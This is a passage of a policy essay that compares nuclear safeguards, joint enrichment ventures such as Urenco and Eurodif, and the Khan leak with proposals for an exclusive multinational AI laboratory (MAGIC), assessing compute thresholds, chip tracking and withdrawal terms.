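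Inspectors at large plants therefore add measures that do not depend on weighing everything. During construction, they check the pipework against the drawings before concrete and radiation make it inaccessible. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave, and instruments measure the level of solution in the tanks. Inspectors stay on site whenever the plant runs. Anyone diverting plutonium would have to defeat several independent systems at once, which is much harder than hiding a small discrepancy in the accounts. This level of inspection is expensive, and it is one reason some governments have preferred to share ownership of such plants.

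### Iraq: correct books, missing factories

Accounting and cameras cover only the places that inspectors know about. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They correctly found the declared material in order, but Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha.

The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying away large magnets while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. The magnets belonged to calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then dropped them as wasteful. The consultants of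 1946 had feared that inspectors would miss a factory working on an unknown principle, but the calutron's principle was public. Inspectors had missed Iraq's calutrons because few experts expected a country to revive the method and the inspectors had no mandate to search for it.

In 1993 the agency responded by launching Programme 93+2, a reform meant to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Officials already had the authority to take some measures, such as environmental sampling at sites they visited. Others required each state's consent, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement through which a state gives that consent.

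A state with an Additional Protocol tells the agency about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and the buildings around its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, often with 24 hours' notice. If they find no sign of anything hidden, the agency may draw the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. At least 136 states have since brought a protocol into force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline to sign one.

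### North Korea: caught, then gone

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. The agency's laboratories found that the chemistry of samples from the plant did not fit this account. North Korea had apparently reprocessed fuel several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

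In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Within weeks the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but the Council only called on it to reconsider. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal and, under a 1994 agreement, froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. That arrangement broke down in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme.

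North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in January 2003. Article X lets a member leave with three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (quoted in Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). North Korea claimed that it needed only one day's notice, because it had suspended its first withdrawal a day before it took effect. Other governments never settled whether the withdrawal was lawful. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

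Under Article X, a state can build up its nuclear industry lawfully as a member and then leave with the plants and the expertise. A treaty for an exclusive AI project would have to specify what a departing member may take with it, because no one can take back model weights once they have been copied.

### Iran: from daily inspections to none

The IAEA also failed to detect Iran's secret nuclear work, which an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, made public in 2002. Inspectors followed up and found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused.

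Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection under the 2015 deal, in return for sanctions relief. The limits, which included a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment, lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, by American estimates. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first after the United States withdrew in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and it later enriched uranium up to 60 per cent.

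Inspectors nevertheless had a good picture of Iran's declared plants. As late as spring 2025 they were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. But they had also found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran failed to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates this vote a year later, but the agency's own documents give the 2025 date.

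Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Director General Rafael Grossi replied that national law could not create obligations for the IAEA, and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's Board passed a resolution criticising it. By February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once, but not into the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February and ended this limited access.

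In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, Grossi set out what his inspectors could no longer establish. The agency estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency could not say how large the stockpile was, where it was, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether enrichment had stopped. It also did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant in June 2025 but had to cancel. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium.

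On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full accounting from Iran. Iran did not comply, and on 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer the country to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in twenty years. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

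Little had changed by 13 November, when Grossi circulated another report. Since the second war began, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium were also unknown. The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it had been unable to verify Iran's stock for seventeen months. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which published the report in Persian, rightly cautions that the report does not prove diversion. Some of the material may lie under rubble. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent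 remains at one site.

Iran may also leave the treaty, as North Korea did. In March, some members of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw, arguing that the NPT had not protected their country from attack. Parliament debated withdrawal again in November. On 23 November, the chairman of its security committee said parliament would urgently pass a bill once the leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

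### Failing to detect and failing to enforce

| Case | Who found the breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Inspectors with special powers after a war | Disarmament under Security Council orders |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | IAEA laboratories and inspectors | Negotiation, but no UN sanctions until 2006 |
| Iran, before 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
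| Iran, 2019–25 | IAEA inspectors | Attack by Israel and the United States, then referral |

Routine safeguards failed to detect the programmes in Iraq before 1991 and in Iran before 2002. The Additional Protocol was a sensible remedy, and the later discovery of uranium traces in Iran suggests the agency's tools had improved. A ban on AI development outside the project would have the same weakness as the old safeguards if inspectors visited only the data centres states had declared.

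Better inspectors would have made little difference in North Korea. The agency identified the false declaration within months, but its members did not agree on a response strong enough to make North Korea reverse course. Enforcement against Iran worked for a time because the major powers, including Russia and China, backed sanctions together and offered to lift them in exchange for concessions. It weakened when the United States left a deal that Iran was still keeping, and by 2026 the permanent members of the Security Council were on opposite sides. A good inspection also does not always prevent the use of force. In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month.

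Force can also destroy the means of detection. The strikes of June 2025 wrecked enrichment plants that inspectors had been monitoring and left it unclear what happened to the uranium. Iran now refuses access partly because it suspects that inspection helps its attackers. It accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes, and it objected again in November 2026, after the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Nothing in these reports shows that inspectors passed on targets. Still, a state under threat of attack has reason to fear anyone who maps its facilities, including inspectors of AI development with a list of its data centres.

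### The case that inspection slowed the bomb

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five of these are the weapon states that the NPT recognises. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it had left. Iraq and Libya secretly broke the rules but did not obtain a bomb.

Safeguards contributed to this record in at least two ways. They made it much riskier to take material from a civilian plant, which was the easiest route to a bomb. Iraq had to build a separate secret industry, which took about a decade and a great deal of money. Since the 1970s, most major exporters have also required safeguards on the reactors, fuel and specialised equipment they sell, so a country that wanted nuclear power usually had to let inspectors in. This leverage depended on a fairly small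 number of suppliers acting together.

Other causes may have mattered more. The United States guaranteed the protection of West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Many other governments never wanted a bomb or could not afford one. The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that inspection works. The 2015 deal with Iran is better evidence. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to limits that made a bomb slower to build, and their work cost the agency about €10 million a year. The deal began to collapse when the United States withdrew for political reasons, while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied.

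## Urenco, Eurodif and Euratom: sharing nuclear production between states

Several Western European governments have produced or bought nuclear fuel together, which goes further than inspecting each other's plants. Their joint bodies are the closest anyone has come to building the Authority proposed in 1946, though none had a worldwide monopoly. Urenco enriches uranium with centrifuges for British, Dutch and German owners. Eurodif enriched it at a plant in France and promised its foreign investors a share of the output. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six states founded in 1957, has a Supply Agency with the exclusive legal right to sign contracts for nuclear material in its member states.

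| | Urenco | Eurodif | Euratom Supply Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Ownership, technology and plants | Ownership and output | An office that signs contracts |
| Who supervises it | Three governments, by unanimous vote | France, under French law | The European Commission |
| What is exclusive | The members' commercial use of centrifuges | Nothing | The right to conclude supply contracts |

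### Three governments and one committee

In the 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing gas centrifuges. Pooling the work would let them offer an alternative to American enrichment and give Germany's neighbours a say in any German plant. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), bars the partners from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme on centrifuges must first offer it to the joint companies, and may go ahead alone only if they have not accepted within four months. Urenco's exclusivity therefore rests on a promise among its members, which did not bind enrichers in other countries, and these went on competing with it.

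The British and Dutch governments each hold a third of Urenco's shares through companies they own, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE hold a sixth each. The shareholders run the business, but a Joint Committee with one representative each from the British, Dutch and German governments controls the technology. The committee must approve the sites of major plants, exports of equipment and any transfer of centrifuge information outside the three countries. It decides unanimously, so one government can block an export the other two want. The companies must carry out its directives.

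Because of this separation, the shares could be sold without ending government control. In May 2013 the Dutch government agreed in principle to sell its third if non-proliferation, safety and security of supply were assured. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that any sale would take place under the treaty. The Dutch government still owns its third.

An electricity company can deliver uranium, pay for enrichment and receive the product without ever seeing a centrifuge. Keeping the technology secret is harder in countries that host a plant, because the machines are on their soil. Urenco has a plant in New Mexico, and France's Georges Besse II plant also uses centrifuges based on Urenco's designs. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and the French company Orano own equally, supplies the machines as a "black box" that the operator can run without receiving the knowledge to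 build it. Urenco and its partners needed separate treaties with the United States and France for these arrangements.

Almelo also handles withdrawal better than the NPT does. Since 1981 any partner has been free to leave with a year's notice, but a departing partner's duties on secrecy, safeguards and weapons continue until the partners agree on something to replace them. No partner has left, so nobody knows how well this would work.

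### Khan's sixteen days at Almelo

Each government protects the shared secrets under its own rules, subject to agreed minimum standards. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, easily got past the Dutch rules. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year he spent 16 days translating documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, without supervision.

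*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file, explains part of the lapse: Khan was cleared only up to "restricted", but a misunderstanding led to his working on secret documents. The Almelo partners had to approve any foreigner who saw such material, and a security officer had to retire for failing to inform their joint body. Khan took documents home, where his wife helped him translate them, and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. The file blames the Dutch, which may reflect its British origin, but the Dutch government did not really dispute that it was at fault. British ministers told Parliament in March 1980 that the Dutch government "deeply" regretted the affair, according to Hansard (1980).

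Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO. In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings, because a centrifuge has about 100 parts and many are difficult to make. Pakistani buyers had already begun ordering from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975. The British file puts one Dutch export at 6,200 special steel tubes. The Dutch government's report, cited in *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980), puts it at 6,500.

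Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return. By the mid-1980s it had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Khan then sold the technology to other countries. From about 1989 his network sent Iran more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. From 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200, and it later ordered parts for 10,000 of a more advanced model. He probably supplied North Korea too, but the dates and quantities are uncertain.

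Accounts differ on which designs Khan used for Pakistan's first centrifuge. Laufer traces it to the German G-1, while Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, traces it mainly to Dutch designs. Both agree that the later, faster model came from the German G-2. The equipment found in Libya fits Slijper's account better, since diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*) that it followed both Dutch and German designs. Khan could take the German designs from a Dutch site only because the partners had pooled their work, which made each country's secrets depend on the others' security.

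Under the treaty, the country where a leak happens is responsible for investigating and prosecuting it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors decided in 1986 not to pursue the case again. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, has said that the Americans twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan. Laufer adds that they wanted to keep monitoring him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that an official Dutch inquiry could not establish conclusively that he had taken secrets deliberately.

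After the blueprints had been taken, the Dutch planned to extend their export controls to printed documents about nuclear technology, according to Hansard.

### Britain's military exception

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which the country has not produced since 1962. It has relied on the United States, which stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1992.

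The Treaty of Almelo does not clearly prohibit Britain from enriching uranium for submarine fuel. It forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs but has no provision on submarine fuel, and its ban on working outside the partnership covers only commercial activity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that Britain could lawfully build a separate military plant with ETC's centrifuges. The partners have no explicit treaty power to stop ETC from supplying them, though they could instruct their representatives at ETC to vote against it.

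The Dutch government told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. A German member of parliament from the Left party argued that the Treaty of Almelo's unanimity rule amounts to a veto, according to taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer*. The panel's narrower reading seems closer to the treaty's text in the case of a separate plant, because the matters on which the committee votes do not include a partner's own military programme.

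The request may also change who owns the company. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* relayed a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Berlin planned to buy the utilities' one-third stake for about €4 billion. Britain had reportedly asked for the purchase to keep Urenco under European control, and American buyers had shown interest. The utilities no longer need a fuel business now that Germany has given up nuclear power, and cash.ch's *Presse* adds that the military work made them uneasy. The German government has not commented.

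An AI treaty with the same wording would let each member train advanced models for its armed forces. A ban on training such models outside the joint project would have to cover military work explicitly, and the members with the strongest armed forces would be the least likely to agree.

### Iran pays for a plant in France

Eurodif's shareholders paid for a plant at Tricastin in southern France and bought enriched uranium from it, but only France knew how the technology worked. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes this as an advantage, because partners who do not operate a plant have little chance to copy it. However, those partners also have to decide on investments in technology they may not understand.

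In the 1970s the Shah of Iran wanted a large nuclear power programme. The French Court of Cassation set out the terms of his investment in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran also took 40 per cent of Sofidif, a joint company with France that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. Its indirect stake was therefore

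0.40 × 0.25 = 10 per cent,

with a right to the same share of the enriched uranium. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The shareholdings in Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* show how little influence this bought. France held 28 per cent directly and had the majority in Sofidif, so it could control 53 per cent of the shares, as well as the site.

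The revolution of 1979 came just as the plant was starting up. Iran's new government stopped its payments and in June announced that it would abandon nuclear power and take no more enriched uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif demanded compensation and persuaded French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan, up to a provisional nine billion francs, as security for their claims. The Court of Cassation upheld the freeze in 1989.

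By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister was in Paris that July to sign a settlement, but he reportedly asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and the signing did not go ahead (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*). France refused to deliver, maintaining that the old contract had expired in 1990. Under a settlement reached at the end of that year, Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, and remained an indirect shareholder. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take uranium. By 2007 France had also blocked Iran's dividends under UN sanctions.

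Iran cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. Its case is weak for 1979, when Iran itself broke the contracts, but stronger for the years after 1991, when Iran still owned part of an enrichment company but could not obtain fuel from it. A country that helped to finance an exclusive AI project abroad would run the same risk if the host state could switch off its access to the models. Owning shares in the project would not help much unless the country also had a copy of the weights or some other leverage over the host.

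### An exclusive right that is rarely used

On paper, Euratom's founders gave a shared body more control than the owners of Urenco or Eurodif did. Article 52 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Supply Agency the first right to buy nuclear materials produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude contracts to supply such materials, whether they come from inside or outside the Community. Article 86 makes the Community the legal owner of fissile material in civilian use. The founders expected uranium to be scarce and wanted one body to share it out without favouring any country's users.

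The expected shortage had not arrived when the Agency began work in 1960. Its rules of that year let power companies and suppliers negotiate directly, then submit the finished contract for approval. Euratom's ownership of nuclear material also means little in practice, because Article 87 gives whoever holds the material an unlimited right to use it. The Agency's exclusive right does not cover contracts to enrich a customer's own uranium, because Article 75 exempts processing, and the European Court of Justice confirmed in 2006 that this includes enrichment.

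Governments have not always respected even this mild arrangement. France bypassed the Agency in the 1960s, arguing that the treaty's chapter on supply had lapsed, until the Court ruled against it in 1971. The Agency does sometimes use its power. In 1994 it approved a German utility's purchase of uranium only on condition that none came from the former Soviet Union, to limit dependence on one source. The utility sued and lost. But when a Portuguese mining company wanted the Agency to find buyers for its unsold uranium, the Agency declined to make anyone buy it, and the courts eventually accepted that decision.

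The Agency works mainly as a check on imports. Its exclusive right has lasted for more than sixty years, partly because the Agency uses it so lightly that members give up little. The right's survival is therefore poor evidence that states would accept a real monopoly over something scarce. An exclusive AI project would have to ration access to the most powerful models, which the Agency has largely avoided doing with nuclear materials.

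### Offers of fuel to countries without plants

A country that can count on buying reactor fuel has less need to enrich uranium itself. From 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued for multinational control of enrichment, and supplier states began to offer guarantees of fuel supply. Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a joint venture on Russian soil. To Iran this looked much like Eurodif, with another nuclear-weapon state as host. Russia opened a multinational enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, and Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took shares in it without receiving the technology. Russia also set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as a reserve for countries that lost their supply.

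The IAEA's own fuel bank opened in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor once. A state may buy from the bank at the market price if its supply has failed and it cannot find another. The state must also have safeguards on all its nuclear material and no unresolved safeguards dispute before the IAEA's Board, but it does not have to renounce enrichment.

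No state is known to have used the bank, and ordinary suppliers have rarely cut off a power reactor for political reasons. The bank can still be valuable as insurance, but its lack of use means that most countries without enrichment plants were not looking for a reason to build one. The United Arab Emirates, for example, renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and buys its fuel under long-term contracts.

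The fuel bank had several drawbacks for countries that wanted their own enrichment plants. One reactor load is too little to reassure a government planning decades of nuclear power, and the uranium still has to go to a factory that can make fuel for that particular reactor. The states most afraid of having their fuel cut off for political reasons are also the most likely to fail the bank's conditions, as Iran would have done because of its safeguards disputes. Many developing countries also feared that a voluntary supply of fuel would become an argument for restricting their right to enrich. When the Board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six countries that abstained.

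Some governments also want enrichment for reasons other than power generation. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine, and a country with its own centrifuges can shorten the route to a bomb without deciding to build one. A fuel bank cannot provide either benefit. When American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium in the spring of 2025, Iran insisted that enrichment continue on its own soil. They had not settled this when Israel attacked Iran in June.

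## MAGIC and other plans for one world laboratory

The European fuel companies pooled production among a few states, and outsiders stayed free to compete with them. In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This plan is much closer to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. The laboratory would put safety ahead of speed and rank among the most secure sites on Earth. It would also be collective, with member states supporting it and sharing its benefits.

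Hausenloy and colleagues argue that many proposals have auditors evaluate a model only once it exists, which is too late if the model gains dangerous abilities quickly during training. Someone therefore has to watch the run as it happens and be able to stop it. They conclude that all such training should take place in one centralised facility, with a moratorium everywhere else. Their argument does not justify going that far, because inspectors with the power to stop a run could also work in several companies' data centres. Unlike those inspectors, a single laboratory would also end competition between builders, which they separately point out favours unsafe systems over safe ones.

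### One-twentieth of GPT-4

The ban on training outside MAGIC would use two compute thresholds. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", developers would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by their own governments. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is in effect the Horizon Threshold. They give no number for the Frontier Threshold.

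OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's training run, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^24 = 20

times the limit, for a model that OpenAI had released seven months before the proposal appeared. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would have been legal. Because the ban applies to training, OpenAI could presumably have gone on selling GPT-4, but neither it nor any rival could have trained another model of that size. Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC would leave most AI development alone, and if one counts projects they are right, since systems for medical imaging or fraud detection need far less computing power. The leading laboratories would still have lost their main line of work.

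The limit is low in hardware terms too. Ten thousand H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach it in just under three days, and a thousand in about a month. Anyone enforcing the ban would have to track clusters much smaller than those used to train frontier models.

This problem would get worse with time. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms may let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power, and they propose lowering the threshold as that happens. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year. After five years the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could reach in three months, so someone could break the law with a few machines in an office. They also acknowledge that a compute threshold may eventually become unworkable. The plan would then need another way to define what only MAGIC may do.

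### Cloud companies and a register of chips

Member states would require cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to refuse any training run above the limit. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs for billing and to enforce their terms of service. That seems too optimistic, because Google trains its models in its own data centres and would be enforcing the ban against itself. Between countries, members would be responsible for "mutual verification", which the paper compares to the hardware inspections in proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

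Chips provide the second line of control. In 2023 most companies that weren't on an American export-control list could buy AI chips without anyone recording where the chips went. MAGIC's members would set up a "chip directory" to track them. They would also withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that refused to join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. With so few buyers and even fewer suppliers, controlling chips could support the treaty, as export conditions on reactors and fuel supported nuclear safeguards.

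### Safe designs before powerful ones

MAGIC would begin with models at roughly the level of GPT-4. Its researchers would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, first matching existing models and then slowly surpassing them. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop building until they had new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues mention two candidates. "Cognitive emulations" would copy human reasoning to stay predictable, while the "open agency model" would separate an AI's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. They admit that little evidence shows either approach works, and that ordinary systems with enough computing power would outperform safe ones.

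MAGIC might never build AGI. Members would be paying for a laboratory that could be right to do nothing for years, while each of them knew that the ordinary methods still worked. Success would also be dangerous, because a technique that got the same ability out of a smaller model would make the largest existing models far more capable if it leaked. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

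### Does one laboratory slow safety research?

A common objection to a single laboratory is that it would slow safety research. Groups that compete or disagree try more ideas and notice each other's mistakes. Under one management, a wrong theory about how to control AI could go unchallenged for a long time, and outsiders would have no comparable models to test it on. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several groups would probably make faster progress, but reply that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers would not have to move to one site, since they can do much of their work remotely. In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", which would lend computing power to outsiders and monitor how they used it.

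The reply restores some of the variety but makes the project somewhat less secure. The project would also still have one budget and one set of political overseers, so the members of a network might agree with each other more than ten independent groups would.

Joint research can slow safety work even without a ban. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a shared safety institute could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies an excuse to do less safety research. Its suggested remedies include joint appointments for company researchers and restrictions on membership. Under MAGIC, companies could not train frontier models, so this excuse would matter less, but the project would need their staff even more.

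Keeping safety research ahead of capability matters most, though. If the ban on outside development held, slow research would mainly delay the benefits of AI, because nobody else could use the time to build something dangerous. If others evaded the ban, slow research could be disastrous, so the objection is strongest when MAGIC has failed to stay exclusive.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks merging frontier AI efforts could improve safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he calls for governments and companies to look more seriously at combining them in one secure, safe and transparent project. Transparency and security conflict in such a project, as they do in MAGIC, where researchers would work in separate compartments and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison.

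### Members who share the results but not the research

Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, because the moratorium works better the more states take part. They also concede that admitting everyone to the research would make theft and misuse more likely. They would therefore keep membership in the moratorium broad but restrict who works in the laboratory, selecting researchers by expertise, security checks, conflicts of interest and, as far as possible, nationality. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, which they cite for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

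Like Iran in Eurodif, most members would therefore have a stake in the output but no access to the technology. Under MAGIC, they would first receive scientific results, such as extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Copying a result costs almost nothing, so the laboratory could give it to everyone. Later, if the laboratory built general systems it could control, members could deploy them and share the profits. The paper calls for a mechanism to divide these gains but does not design one.

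The early benefits are a weak reason to join. A company trained AlphaFold, a narrow system, with far less than 10^24 FLOP, and companies could legally keep building such systems outside MAGIC. A government would have more to gain from the later, general systems, but the laboratory would have the most reason to keep those to itself.

### The route to a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They offer only a rough sequence, in which the United States and a few other countries with authority over most advanced AI development would each impose a national moratorium, followed by an international treaty based on these moratoria and then MAGIC. The consultants of 1946 also left the transition to diplomats, and their plan stalled during that transition. This order is better for outsiders than Baruch's was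 because the leading country would restrain itself first, but for the same reason it requires far more of the United States. The paper has no voting rule or withdrawal terms, and it does not mention members' armed forces.

Critics of a moratorium say that the first country to stop would simply hand the lead to another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this case by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) replies that under certain conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest. An invented example shows how this could be so. Let a government value a superintelligence it controls at 100, a loss of control at −1,000 and a mutual ban at zero. If *r* is its own estimate of the chance of losing control,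 breaking the ban is worth

100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*,

which is negative whenever *r* is above about 9 per cent. Governments that all believed the risk to be higher than this would keep the ban without much policing, but a single optimist would break it. The same sum applies to the exclusive project, since its members should let it build only once they think that it has brought *r* well below that level.

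It is also unclear how determined the rivals are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to race. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended such a sprint, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One company's investment plan, like Alibaba's, is poor evidence of what agreement the Chinese government would sign. But Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and uncertainty about who is ahead would make either side reluctant to stop.

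### CFCs, wartime secrecy and medicines

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as the main precedent for MAGIC. Under it, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry switched largely to other chemicals. The protocol shows that almost every government can agree to ban a profitable technology. However, it did not give one body the sole right to make CFCs or their replacements, which competing companies went on selling. The replacements also did nearly the same job at a bearable cost, whereas nobody yet has a safe substitute for the most capable AI. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo that argues for an IAEA-like body, uses the ozone treaties to argue that states should agree politically first and then tighten the controls step by step with expert advice. On that reading, the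 precedent supports inspection better than it supports MAGIC.

The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project as an example of security. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept its purpose secret from the American public until the end of the war, but Soviet spies at Los Alamos learned a good deal of the secret. As an example of sharing benefits, the paper cites the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which it credits with giving poorer countries access to medicines. But TRIPS mainly required those countries to protect patents, and they had to campaign for years to confirm the exceptions that let them make cheap copies.

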